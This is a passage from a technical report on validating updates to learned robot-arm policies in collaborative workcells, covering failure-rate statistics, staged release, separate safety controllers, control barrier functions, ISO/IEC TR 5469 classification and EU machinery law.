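None of these documents contains a procedure for learned policies, but their requirements suggest one. It needs a frozen version to work on, so the factory must stop training before it begins:

1. The engineer gives the new version a number and stores it with its training records.
2. The engineer checks whether the arm's task, the layout of the bench or the group of people who work there has changed. If so, the integrator repeats the whole risk assessment and then validates the application again.
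3. If not, the new version runs through a set of test situations, first in simulation and then on the real arm with nobody in reach. The computer logs the path, elbow height, stopping posture, grip and leading surface, and the distance to anything that could trap a hand.
4. The computer compares the log with the assessed envelope. If a contact, load or posture lies outside it, the integrator reopens the affected entries in the risk assessment and repeats the tests that depend on them.
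5. If everything lies inside, the engineer checks that something other than the policy keeps it there. Where hardware or a safety function does so, the old tests still hold and the engineer can release the version without new ones.

A log of 500 runs in which the arm kept its elbow low does not show that the elbow will stay low when the tray is nearly empty. A height limit in the safety controller prevents the elbow from rising too high, whatever the load. If the controller has no such limit, the integrator has to add one, assess the hazard as if the elbow could rise, or rely on statistical evidence that it will stay low.

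The table applies the procedure to three updates at the example bench.

| Update | What the comparison finds | What the integrator repeats |
|---|---|---|
| The arm grips each part two millimetres further along | Same path and same leading surface. The gripper's jaws enclose the edges of the part | Nothing. The engineer files the log |
| The arm approaches from the left, raises its elbow and leads with an edge | New trapping point, new posture, sharper contact | The tests for those contacts, and the stopping test if the arm stretches beyond the tested reach |
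| The arm learns to hand finished parts to the worker | New task, with a person's hand at the end of every cycle | The whole risk assessment and validation |

The first verdict depends on the gripper. If its jaws left the edges uncovered, a two-millimetre shift could expose a corner, and the update would belong in the second row.

For the approach from the left, the integrator starts with the sharp edge. Contact with it fails at any speed, so the integrator has to cover it or make the policy hold the part differently. The elbow needs a height limit and a functional test to confirm that the limit works. Then the integrator clamps the instrument to the left side of the fixture. Suppose the force there peaks at 230 newtons and settles at 135. Both values are below their limits, but 135 is too close to its limit of 140 given how much instruments differ. The integrator lowers the force limit in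 the safety controller and measures again.

The risk from the falling part needs only a new estimate, not a measurement. The assessment may also have assumed that the worker could dodge. DGUV's packaging guide allows this assumption only if the movement is slow, its direction is predictable, the worker can recognise the danger and there is room to step back. The direction is less predictable right after an update than it was before.

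A policy that changes after every correction cannot complete the first step, because no version lasts long enough to be assigned a number. Such a policy can be used only where hardware or safety functions keep every quantity that the assessment relies on within its limits.

### How many clean cycles are enough

Where nothing enforces a limit, the factory can try to show by repetition that the policy keeps to it. Let p be the probability that the arm leaves the assessed envelope in one cycle. The chance of n clean cycles in a row is

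(1 − p)ⁿ

If the arm has probability p of leaving the envelope in each cycle, and cycles are independent, the chance of n clean cycles in a row is (1 − p)^n. The tester can reject any value of p that makes this chance less than 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean cycles, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the arm leaves the envelope less than once in 1,000 cycles.

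| Claim about the policy | Clean cycles needed | Time at 30 seconds per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 cycles | 300 | 2.5 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 250 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in a million hours | 360 million | 3 million hours, or about 340 years |

With one failure, the tester needs a longer run of about 4,740 cycles, or nearly 40 hours, to support the claim of 1 in 1,000.

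The last row of the table is the upper limit for PL d, the default grade for a protective stop. Engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of the components, the duplication of channels and the share of faults that the system detects automatically, because confirming it by observation would take centuries. They also follow strict rules for designing the software. No comparable calculation exists for a neural network with a billion parameters. A policy that has passed the 25-hour test could still fail 0.12 times an hour, which is 120,000 times the PL d limit.

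Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 cycles is acceptable depends on what a failure leads to. Suppose a failure makes the arm close the gap on the left of the fixture, and the worker's hand is there in 2% of cycles. If the two events are unrelated, they coincide once in 50,000 cycles, or about every 52 eight-hour shifts at 960 cycles per shift. They probably are related, because people reach in when the arm is doing something odd, so the real interval may be shorter. Whether the squeeze injures the worker then depends on the force limit.

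The arithmetic also assumes that the policy stays the same throughout the test and that the system detects every failure. A factory can easily break these assumptions. For example, if the only sensor is in the fixture, the system would record a success even when the arm passes too close to the worker's face while delivering the part.

The cycles must resemble normal work. If the tray is nearly empty in 5% of cycles, a run of 3,000 includes only about 150 such cycles. For that condition alone, the bound on the failure rate is 3/150, or 1 in 50.

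The cycles must also be independent, but parts from the same tray share lighting, worker and tray position. Suppose the 3,000 cycles come from 60 trays of 50 parts, with a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within a tray. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, leaving about 508 effective trials. The bound then rises from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 170. Testing ten parts from each of 300 trays would give much stronger evidence with the same number of cycles.

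Every update resets the count of clean cycles. A bench that runs for two eight-hour shifts a day completes 1,920 cycles, so tests of a policy that changes nightly can never support a claimed failure rate below about 1 in 640. Clean cycles can be added up across versions only if no version is worse than the last, which is what the test was supposed to show. If 60 updates in a row pass a thorough check and the training process has not changed, the rule of three suggests that fewer than 5% of its updates are bad. At a factory that updates daily, one bad update in 20 would still mean more than one a month.

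### Simulation, regression suites and staged release

In simulation, a hundred benches running at normal speed finish 3,000 cycles in 15 minutes. The resulting bound is for the simulated bench and applies to the real one only as far as the two behave alike. Geometry transfers fairly well, so a simulator can show that a new version raises the elbow or takes the left route. Contact forces depend on friction, flexing joints and the give of a hand, which are harder to model. In 2017, DGUV hoped that manufacturers' simulation tools would one day replace force measurements, but noted that no such tools were available yet. The 2025 edition still requires the measurement. For updates, simulation is most useful for identifying which measurements to repeat.

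A regression suite is a fixed set of test situations that every new version has to pass. At the bench, it could include crooked parts, a nearly empty tray, glare on the camera and every situation in which an earlier version went wrong. It can catch the forgetting described earlier. It should record the arm's route, speed and posture, and whether it completed the task. Its weakness is that engineers choose the situations. If they train new versions until one passes, the suite gradually becomes a training target, and passing becomes weaker evidence of how the policy will behave in new situations. It helps to keep some situations secret from the people who train the policy.

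In a staged release, the factory exposes people to a new version gradually. The version might first run alongside the old one, computing commands that the arm does not carry out. Engineers can compare the two, but only in situations that the old version leads to. Ross and colleagues' argument about copied behaviour applies here too, since a policy's own mistakes lead to situations that the comparison did not cover. The new version therefore also has to move the arm, at first with nobody nearby, then at reduced speed beside a worker who knows about the change, and finally at normal speed.

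Experiments give some support for this caution. In Amin and colleagues' box-folding test (2025), the first retrained version was slower than the original, and trying it on one bench first would have kept it off the rest of the line. Pathak and Krishna (2026) found that the same list of corrections can produce different policies, so the factory should also keep a complete copy of every released version in case it needs to go back to one.

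None of this has become routine for large robot models. In their 2026 survey, Kube and colleagues graded 324 of them against 149 criteria for industrial use. The criteria cover the surrounding tools and safety provisions as well as the models' abilities. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and most were strong in one area and weak elsewhere. A language model helped make the more than 48,000 judgements, which the team checked against those of experts, so the overall results are more reliable than any single score.

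### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical regulators have faced a similar problem with software that reads scans or heart signals and improves with new data. In the United States, a manufacturer ordinarily has to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer describe certain changes in the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance on them for devices that use artificial intelligence in December 2024.

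Under the guidance, the manufacturer's plan should have three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes, which should be few and specific enough to test. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, evaluate the result and deliver the update, with pass marks fixed beforehand. In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. If a new version misses the pass mark, the manufacturer does not release it. A change that falls outside the plan or gives the device a new intended use goes back through the ordinary process.

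Caption Health was an early user of plans for future modifications. Its software guides medical staff as they take ultrasound pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised the software with such a plan in February 2020, almost three years before these plans appeared in the law.

An integrator could write the same three documents for the example bench. The description might allow the policy to shift its grip by up to five millimetres and take any path that stays to the right of the fixture and below a set height. The protocol would specify who reviews the corrections, which situations the regression suite contains and how many clean cycles a version needs. If that number were 3,000, the factory could release a version every month but not every day. In the impact assessment, the integrator would explain why the existing force measurements cover every permitted change.

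The forty corrections towards the left would fall outside this plan. The integrator would discover this when reviewing the first one, and could either reject them or assess the left side before the arm learned to go there. The worker would also need to know the decision, or they would keep correcting the arm without it learning from them.

Factories would have no counterpart to the FDA, which reviews a medical device's change plan before anyone relies on it. The integrator of a robot application usually signs for its safety without outside review. A factory's plan would be an agreement between integrator and employer, and Part 2 does not exempt a change from reassessment just because it was planned. Factories could pay an outside expert to review the plan, but for most of them this would be voluntary.

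Testing is also harder for a robot than for medical software. A manufacturer of scan-reading software can run the old and new versions on the same stored scans and compare their answers, because an answer does not alter the next scan. A robot's movement changes what its camera sees next and where the worker puts their hands, so stored images can test only part of its behaviour. A medical manufacturer can also often test one version for all its customers, while two benches with the same arm and policy may need separate force measurements if one has a shelf post beside the fixture.

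## Keeping the safety functions separate from the learned policy

In the arrangement that fits existing standards most easily, the learned policy proposes each movement, and a safety controller that training cannot alter allows it, limits it or stops the arm. An update changes only the proposals, so the validated limits stay in force. For many hazards, this removes the need to prove each new version of the policy safe by running it repeatedly without incident. Few factories could run enough cycles to do that for every version.

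### One command from camera to motor

Suppose the arm at the example bench has picked up a part, and the risk assessment allows the gripper to move at up to 0.85 metres per second. In a typical design, a command takes this route:

1. The policy receives a camera image and the joint angles, and computes that the gripper should move left at 1.1 metres per second.
2. The robot's ordinary motion controller converts this into joint speeds. Its own limit is 0.70 metres per second, so it scales the command down and the arm moves more slowly than the policy proposed.
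3. The drives turn the motors.
4. The safety controller reads the joint angles through its own channels and calculates how fast the gripper and elbow are moving and where they are.
5. If every value is within its limit, the safety controller does nothing. Otherwise it triggers a protective stop, and the arm brakes whatever the policy commands next.

The ordinary motion controller does most of the speed limiting, but safety does not depend on it. If a software fault let the full 1.1 metres per second through, the safety controller would still stop the arm. If the safety controller needs 0.04 seconds to react, an arm accelerating at 2.5 metres per second squared gains another 0.1 metres per second in that time. The integrator therefore has to set the safety limit at 0.75 metres per second to keep the true speed below 0.85.

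A sensor that detects people should send its signal straight to the safety controller. If the signal passed through the computer that runs the policy, a crash or a bad update there could keep the robot from stopping.

### Monitored speed, space and standstill

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 Part 1 treats these checks as defined safety functions. Hartmann and colleagues report that a binding annex lists each function with the event that triggers it and the result it must produce. Speed monitoring covers other parts of the robot as well as the gripper, so it can detect an elbow swinging out quickly while the gripper barely moves. Software limits keep the arm inside a set space.

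Monitored standstill suits the moment when the worker reaches into the fixture. The arm holds still with its motors powered, and the safety controller stops it if it starts to move. The policy can keep computing commands, even wrong ones, during this time. When the worker's hands are clear, the arm can continue without a full restart. After some other stops, a restart interlock keeps the arm still until a person resets it.

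According to Hartmann and colleagues, these functions generally have to reach PL d or its counterpart, SIL 2, in Class II robots, which include most industrial arms, though some functions, such as the emergency stop, have a lower default. The grade applies to the whole chain from sensor to brake, so a PL d controller acting on the signal from an ungraded camera does not provide a PL d function.

The manufacturer now has to document each function's grade, its rate of dangerous failures, the share of faults it detects by itself and its response time. The integrator needs the response time for calculations like the one above. Part 1 also requires protection against corrupted, delayed or disguised messages on the network that carries safety signals. This matters more for a learning robot, because the computer that runs its policy may exchange large amounts of training data over a network.

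### Settings that training cannot change

A safety function works properly only if its settings are correct. Engineers call these settings parameters, but they are different from the parameters of a neural network. The 2025 edition has a new clause on parameterisation, the process of entering and checking these settings. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the ways to check them include identifiers and checksums.

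A checksum is a short number calculated from a longer set of data. A crude one would add the settings together. If the speed limit is 750 millimetres per second, the height limit 900 millimetres and the force limit 140 newtons, the checksum is 1,790. If somebody raises the speed limit to 950, the checksum becomes 1,990, and comparing it with the number recorded at validation shows that a setting has changed. Simple addition would miss a change that raised one setting and lowered another by the same amount, so real checksums use calculations that make such coincidences very unlikely.

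At the example bench, the integrator would record the checksum after validation, and the engineer who releases a new policy would compare the current checksum with it before the arm restarts. A match shows that the settings have not changed, but not that they are right for the original application or for the new policy's movements.

A checksum also gives little protection against someone who can rewrite both the settings and the recorded checksum. Part 1 now requires the manufacturer to assess cyber threats and, where a threat could affect safety, to add measures such as user authentication. For a learning robot, the simplest measure is to give the training computer no access to the safety settings. The factory can also calculate a checksum for the policy file to confirm that the version on the arm is the one engineers tested.

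### Control barrier functions

A protective stop interrupts the work even when a slightly different movement would have been safe. A control barrier function lets software make that small change instead. Engineers define a function h of the state x, which includes the positions and speeds of the arm and the person, so that h(x) ≥ 0 whenever the state is safe. The states that meet this condition form the safe set. The software then accepts only commands that satisfy

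ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number. As the margin h shrinks, the condition slows the rate at which the arm may use up what is left.

Suppose h is the distance between gripper and worker minus 0.25 metres, and α is 2 per second. The condition then gives these limits:

| Distance | Margin h | What the condition allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 m | 0.40 m | The gap may close at up to 0.8 m/s |
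| 0.35 m | 0.10 m | The gap may close at up to 0.2 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0 | The gap may not close at all |
| 0.20 m | −0.05 m | The gap must open at 0.1 m/s or more |

If the arm always approaches as fast as the condition permits, the margin after t seconds is h(0)·e^(−αt), which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. A larger α lets the arm approach faster and slow down later.

To choose a command, the software solves a small optimisation problem many times a second. It looks for the command u that minimises

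‖u − u_policy‖²

among all commands that satisfy the condition. Suppose the margin is 0.10 metres and the policy proposes moving 0.6 metres per second towards the worker and 0.3 sideways. The nearest permitted command is 0.2 towards the worker and still 0.3 sideways. The filter removes only the part of the movement that causes the problem, which is why an arm controlled this way can slide around a person instead of stopping.

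The worker's movement also matters. If the worker leans in at 0.5 metres per second with the same margin, the arm has to back away at 0.3 metres per second. An arm cannot reverse instantly, so a barrier based only on the current distance can require a change in speed that the motors cannot produce.

### A barrier based on the ISO 10218 distance rule

In June 2026, Parma and colleagues addressed this problem by including the emergency stop in the barrier. Their h is the smallest distance there would be between the person and the robot if the robot began an emergency stop now, minus a 0.25-metre buffer. The prediction assumes that the arm keeps moving for a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second, while the person keeps accelerating at the present rate. The usual distance rule assumes instead that the person keeps walking towards the robot at constant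 speed, so it slows the arm even when the person is already turning away.

Parma and colleagues tested the design on a UR10e arm hanging from the ceiling. A camera tracked 18 points on the person's body, and a radar-based sensor checked the person's position. The software chose new joint accelerations 500 times a second. One version looked for the command nearest to the planned one, as in the example above. The other could also slow the arm along its path, and it allowed only small detours. In simulation, both versions and the usual rule faced the same recorded human movements:

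| Controller | Laps in 15,000 s | Target points reached | Average share of planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual distance rule | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Barrier, free to swerve | 994 | 62.9% | Not applicable |
| Barrier, slows and makes small detours | 789 | 92.9% | 81% |

The version that slowed down also stayed closer to its path. Its average error was 1.4 centimetres against 3.8 in simulation, and 1.1 against 2.3 on the real arm. But it still missed about one target point in fourteen. At the example bench, some of those misses might leave a part short of the fixture.

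Parma and colleagues conclude that their method "mathematically guarantees safety", but the guarantee depends on its assumptions. In a test on the real robot, h fell below zero several times when the person moved quickly. At some of those moments the arm was still moving towards the person, because its motors could not reverse fast enough. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger buffer, which would reduce the gain in speed.

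If no command satisfies all the conditions, the controller brakes as hard as it can. When the software failed to find an answer within its two milliseconds, however, it repeated the previous command. This happened in 0.0004% of cycles, which at 500 cycles a second is about seven times an hour. Repeating a command for two milliseconds is usually harmless. But PL d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, so someone would have to show that almost none of these repeats could be dangerous.

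Parma and colleagues ran the filter in Python on a desktop processor and report no Performance Level for it. A correct filter with accurate inputs provably keeps the arm in the safe set, but a Performance Level requires evidence about the hardware and software that run the filter, including how often they fail and whether they detect their own faults. An integrator could in principle gather that evidence for a barrier filter, but it would also have to cover the body-tracking camera and the optimisation software.

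Without that evidence, the filter can serve as ordinary control software with a validated safety function beneath it. This would work well at the example bench, where force and pressure limits provide most of the protection. The filter would steer the arm away from the worker's hands, and the safety controller would enforce the speed limit if the filter failed. In an application that relies on distance, most of the benefit would disappear, because the validated function would still apply the usual distance rule and slow or stop the arm whenever the filter allowed a higher speed. A factory would have to validate the predictive filter itself to achieve the 789 laps.

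The experiments also used a fixed pick-and-place path. A barrier filter treats commands from a learned policy the same way as commands for a fixed path, but an updated policy may bring the arm close to people more often, and so lead to more of the situations where the barrier function h went negative.

### Switching to a simpler controller

A system can leave the policy's commands unadjusted until something goes wrong, then hand the arm to a controller simple enough to verify. In the simplest case, that controller stops the arm. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes this approach as a back-up, and distinguishes it from supervision, which restricts a learned component to a safe set of actions, and from redundancy, which combines the outputs of several learned components.

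*Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) describes a more flexible safety controller for a cell in which an operator, a robot arm and a spot welder share work. Sensors in the original cell triggered an emergency stop if anyone approached the welder or reached into the workbench while the machines were active. The new controller can respond in several ways. If the operator enters the guarded area, it switches off the welder and adjusts the robot's speed to the operator's distance. If the operator comes close to the welding spot, it holds the robot still. Work resumes once the operator has left and completed a reset.

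Gleirscher and Calinescu built the controller by modelling the cell as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, including cases in which a faulty sensor misses the operator. A computer then searched the possible controllers for one that met the safety requirements and performed well on measures such as productivity. A model checker can examine such a controller exhaustively because the controller chooses among a small number of modes, but nobody can do that with a neural network that processes camera images. The proof holds only for the model, so it doesn't cover an operator who enters the cell in a way the model omits.

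The difficult part of this design is deciding when to switch to the back-up. ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, discuss this problem in a technical report, TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The switch has to happen while the back-up can still reach a safe state, which for a moving arm means allowing for its momentum. A monitor can check the policy's outputs for commands that break a known limit, or its inputs for situations unlike those in the training data. At the example bench, an input monitor might slow the arm when the tray is nearly empty, if all the corrections came from fuller trays. But simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal every gap in the training data, and a network's confidence is a poor guide because it can be high when the output is wrong.

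A switch is easier to verify than a barrier filter but disrupts the work more. According to the report, supervision can also be too tight. If simple limits override the policy most of the time, they largely determine how the arm behaves, and the factory gains little from the learning.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar pairing for cars, in which a simple monitor checks a complex learned component and switches the car to a safe state. Car makers grade safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. The paper suggests that a monitor verified to ASIL B could support a learned component responsible for an ASIL D function. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because such a monitor is enough only if the learned component has itself been shown to meet part of the requirement. If an integrator cannot assign any grade to a policy because it will change next month,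 the monitor has to meet the full requirement alone.

### What the safety controller does not measure

Keeping the safety functions separate from the learned policy works only for quantities that the safety controller measures or calculates correctly. Suppose somebody fits a gripper that is 10 centimetres longer than the one in the settings. If the wrist turns at 2 radians per second, the extra length adds 0.2 metres per second at the tip. The safety controller calculates a speed of 0.75 metres per second and lets the movement continue, but the tip moves at 0.95, faster than the 0.85 that the risk assessment allows. The tip can also reach 10 centimetres beyond the software limits. The settings checksum still matches because nobody changed the settings. A tool connector that identifies the gripper to the safety controller would reveal the mismatch.

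The safety controller also cannot detect that the tray contains a sharper or heavier part than the integrator assessed. A policy that has learned to handle many kinds of parts may pick up the wrong part successfully, where a conventional program would have dropped it or stopped.

A robot can injure someone by releasing a part even when its arm is still. Opening the gripper breaks no speed or space limit, so a controller that monitors only the arm allows it. The integrator can connect the gripper to the safety controller and allow it to open only above the tray or the fixture. This rule would apply to every later version of the policy, but it would also prevent the arm from learning to hand parts to the worker.

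Frequent stops also reduce output. The example bench runs 1,920 cycles a day. If one cycle in 200 ends in a protective stop that takes a minute to clear, the bench loses about ten minutes a day. If an update raises this to one cycle in 20, it loses more than an hour and a half, and a supervisor may be tempted to raise the speed limit or shrink the protected zone. The checksum would reveal either change only if somebody compared it. It would be better to count the stops during a staged release and reject a version that causes many more of them. The extra stops show that the policy is relying on the safety controller to correct it.

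The training data should also distinguish what the policy proposed from what the arm did. If the filter reduced a proposed speed from 0.6 to 0.2 and the attempt succeeded, recording the attempt under the original command would teach the policy that 0.6 works. As it kept practicing, the policy could then propose faster and faster movements, and the consequences would stay hidden until the factory changed or removed the filter.

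These gaps remain even when a worker has a stop button. TR 5469 cautions that human supervision sometimes fails to reduce risk enough and can add new risks. Its example is a driver who takes over from a cautious self-driving car without realising the road is icy. A worker might likewise push the arm out of a slow detour that was keeping a sharp part away from a colleague.

### How functional-safety standards classify learned components

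Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on control systems and other protective measures working correctly. IEC 61508, its basic standard for all industries, defines a safety function as one meant to achieve or maintain a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event" (quoted in Egawa and Mariani). A protective stop that prevents the arm from striking a hand fits this definition, but the policy's command to move a part to the fixture does not, even though a bad command can cause an injury.

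IEC 61508 expects engineers to specify what safety software should do, write it to that specification and test it against the specification. A neural network gets its behaviour from examples, so much of the specification is implicit in the training data. TR 5469 observes that mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some forbid it. The report proposes a classification with two scales. One scale, the usage level, describes how closely a learned component is involved in safety:

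| Usage level | Role of the learned component | Possible example at the bench | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions | A detector that stops the arm when a hand comes too close | No |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model that helps diagnose a worn brake | No |
| B1, B2 | A tool for developing the safety system | A program that helps write the safety controller's software | No |
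| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A policy that changes how often the arm needs a protective stop | No |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A policy that engineers have fully isolated from the safety functions | Yes |

The other scale, the technology class, describes how well engineers can justify the component. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I. They are only partly sufficient for Class II, so engineers have to add other methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. One system can contain components of several classes. For example, the software libraries that do a network's arithmetic may be Class I, while the trained network is Class II or III.

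At level D, the class doesn't matter, because ordinary safety functions control the risk. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) takes this approach in a design for places where hydrogen might leak. A learned model predicts how the gas will spread and shows operators the result. A separate emergency shutdown system with conventional logic provides the safety function and does not depend on the prediction.

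A robot policy behind a safety controller may belong at level C rather than level D, because the report's example for level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate, meaning how often a safety system has to act. An update that raises protective stops from ten a day to nearly a hundred changes that rate. On this reading, the policy belongs at level C, where the report allows only offline learning. Reviewed batches of corrections could still qualify if the factory treats each one as a modification. A policy that changes while it works would need evidence that its changes cannot affect the safety functions at all, including how often they act.

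Nemko, a testing and certification company, points out that a technical report offers guidance and sets no mandatory requirements, so none of this is binding. ISO and the IEC are turning the material into a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute's entry for Part 1, describes requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and for AI as a development tool, all for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. DIN still listed Part 1 as a project in May 2026. Part 2 will give guidance on the same three uses, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 will contain examples. Comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

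### When the learned component detects people

Suppose the factory adds a camera above the bench and trains a network to recognise hands, so that the arm stops when a hand gets too close. The network is now part of the safety function. If it misses a hand, even a reliable safety controller lets the arm keep moving, because it never receives the signal to stop.

This detector is at level A1. TR 5469 considers a comparable network, which processes camera images for a self-driving car, and places it in Class II. The engineers have to define what a pedestrian can look like, check whether the network still works on scenes unlike its training images, and test whether small disturbances change its output. They also have to specify the data. In the report's example, two people label each image independently, and a third labels a random tenth.

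The specification for the bench would have to include bare and gloved hands, dark and light sleeves, left- and right-handed workers, and a hand half hidden behind the gripper. Engineers could add a second detector as a check, but two networks trained on the same images may miss the same hand. The report therefore recommends that the detectors differ in training data, labelling rules, development teams and sensors. Combining camera and radar, as Parma and colleagues did, is one way to vary the sensors.

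A learned safety component can also become wrong without changing. TR 5469 describes a model that estimates from sensor readings how close a person may safely come to a machine. If the machine becomes faster and the model doesn't account for the change, the old safe distance is too short, even though the sensor and the model work as before. A policy update that makes the arm faster could cause the same problem in a detector that the factory had deliberately left unchanged.

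There is little public evidence of certified safety sensors that rely on learned detection of people. The certified people-tracking systems that Parma and colleagues mention followed a 2022 IEC specification for camera-based protective devices, but their certification does not establish how much of the tracking was learned. Begg (2026), in *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, reports the certification of a sensor that uses sound to perceive its surroundings in three dimensions. The manufacturer describes it as the first of its kind, according to Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* (2026). The certification shows that assessors will accept new kinds of sensing for mobile robots and factory equipment, but not whether they would accept a network that learned to recognise people from examples,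 let alone one that keeps learning.

### Correcting a safety sensor

Workers could correct the hand detector much as they correct the arm, by pressing a button when it makes a mistake. But they would reliably notice only its needless stops, not the hands it misses. Suppose the detector stops the arm needlessly once in 100 cycles and misses a hand once in 10,000. Over five days at the bench, it would make about 96 needless stops and miss about one hand. The worker would probably not notice the miss, because the arm usually passes without touching anyone. Training on these reports would therefore push the detector towards stopping less often, and it would miss more hands.

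When an updated policy makes a mistake, the safety controller beneath it still enforces its limits. A detector that performs the safety function has no such controller beneath it unless the integrator adds one. After every update, the factory would therefore have to gather new evidence that the safety function itself is reliable. A few days of clean operation would fall far short of this, as the failure-rate arithmetic in the previous section shows.

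A correction to the detector can also spread to other cases, as corrections to the policy do. TR 5469 notes that in conventional safety software, each protective measure usually works independently, so engineers can test it on its own. In a trained network, examples added to address one risk can weaken the protection against another. Teaching the detector to ignore a grey cable could make it worse at recognising a grey glove.

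The report's advice on modifications is closer to the reviewed batches described earlier. It recommends that engineers foresee what might trigger a change, write a protocol for changing the model as part of the original safety planning, analyse the impact of each change, and repeat the validation as far as the impact requires. It treats regular updates as manageable through a controlled process, and distinguishes them from the changes an individual robot makes to its own network as it learns.

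A factory could still use workers' reports if the learned detector can only add protection. A validated sensor that never learns would still be able to stop the arm. The learned detector would run beside it and could slow the arm earlier or request extra stops, but could not cancel a stop or extend a limit. If an update made the learned detector worse, the arm would still have the protection that the integrator originally validated. This arrangement fits level C, which includes techniques that clearly reduce risk further and whose failure is not critical. The learned detector would add its own needless stops to those of the validated sensor. Workers might also come to expect the early slowdown and reach in sooner, so the integrator would have to calculate the separation distance as if the learned detector were not there.

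## European machinery law on robots that learn after sale

In the European Union, a company that puts a robot bench into service must comply with machinery law, whichever standards it follows. On 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the Machinery Directive of 2006. Under the Regulation, a factory can usually update a learned policy without a new legal assessment if the bench's builder planned for the update. The builder must assess the planned changes before the robot first starts work.

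### Gaps in the old Directive

The Directive has no rules for machines that learn. In February 2020, the European Commission reported that EU product safety law, including the Directive, had gaps in how it covered artificial intelligence, connected devices and robotics. While preparing a replacement, the Commission singled out three sources of risk: robots working directly with people, machines connected to networks, and software updates that change a machine's behaviour. It also feared that the gaps would put some manufacturers at an unfair disadvantage.

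The Regulation requires protection against moving parts to suit the way people and the machine share the space, and to cover psychological stress as well as injury. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software against corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any modification to its installed software. For updates, foreseen changes must be assessed in advance, and the Regulation's definition of "substantial modification" determines when a later change needs a new assessment.

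### Who counts as the manufacturer

A robot arm on its own is partly completed machinery, so its maker supplies only assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation. The integrator is legally the manufacturer of the finished machine, and so is a factory that builds a bench for its own use.

The legal manufacturer assesses the risks, compiles the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. Annex I of the Regulation lists machinery that needs a stricter procedure, and industrial robots are not on the list. For most benches, the integrator can therefore use internal production control, which involves no outside body.

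### Assessing changes before they happen

Annex III contains the mandatory essential health and safety requirements. Its general principles require the risk assessment to include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as "an intended evolution" of the machine's self-evolving behaviour. According to recital 32, the assessment should also address software updates foreseen at that time. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but create no duties by themselves. Recital 32 is relevant to robots that learn in reviewed batches because it covers any foreseen update, whether engineers or the machine itself makes the change.

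An integrator who sells an arm that learns from pushes can hardly claim that the pushes were unforeseen. The integrator could have foreseen from the start that workers would teach the arm routes where nobody had measured the contact forces, although nobody could have predicted that one worker would push it forty times to the left to get a better view. The integrator can meet the duty by assessing a range of possible routes, or by preventing the arm from leaving the range already assessed.

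Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must also communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. At the bench, a lamp on each side of the fixture could light up before the arm approaches from that side. The lamps would help most on the day after an update, when a colleague on the next shift still expects the arm to come from the right.

### What the control system must prevent

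Section 1.2.1 of Annex III sets out requirements for control systems. Several of them bear directly on a robot that learns:

| Requirement | Possible meaning at the bench |
|---|---|
| A self-evolving machine must not perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space" | The arm may not swing its elbow outside the set space, or start handing parts to the worker |
| Neither the machine nor its operators may modify settings or rules, even in the learning phase, where this could lead to hazardous situations | Corrections may not raise a monitored speed limit or teach the arm a dangerous route |
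| The machine's parameters must not change in an uncontrolled way, where this could lead to hazardous situations | Nobody may let training run without limits on its effects |
| It must be possible at all times to correct a self-evolving machine to maintain its inherent safety | The factory can stop the learning and restore an earlier version |
| The control system of a self-evolving machine must enable recording of the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and retention of that data for one year | A learned hand detector records when it stopped the arm |
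| A log must cover interventions and each version of the safety software for five years after upload | An inspector can find out which detector was running on a given day |

The ban on modifications appears twice. In the first passage, it follows a rule that the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions as part of the risk assessment, so it could be read as protecting only those limits. The second passage stands alone and refers to settings and rules in general, so it arguably covers the learned policy as well. On that reading, when an operator corrects the arm to teach it a new route, the correction is a modification made during a learning phase.

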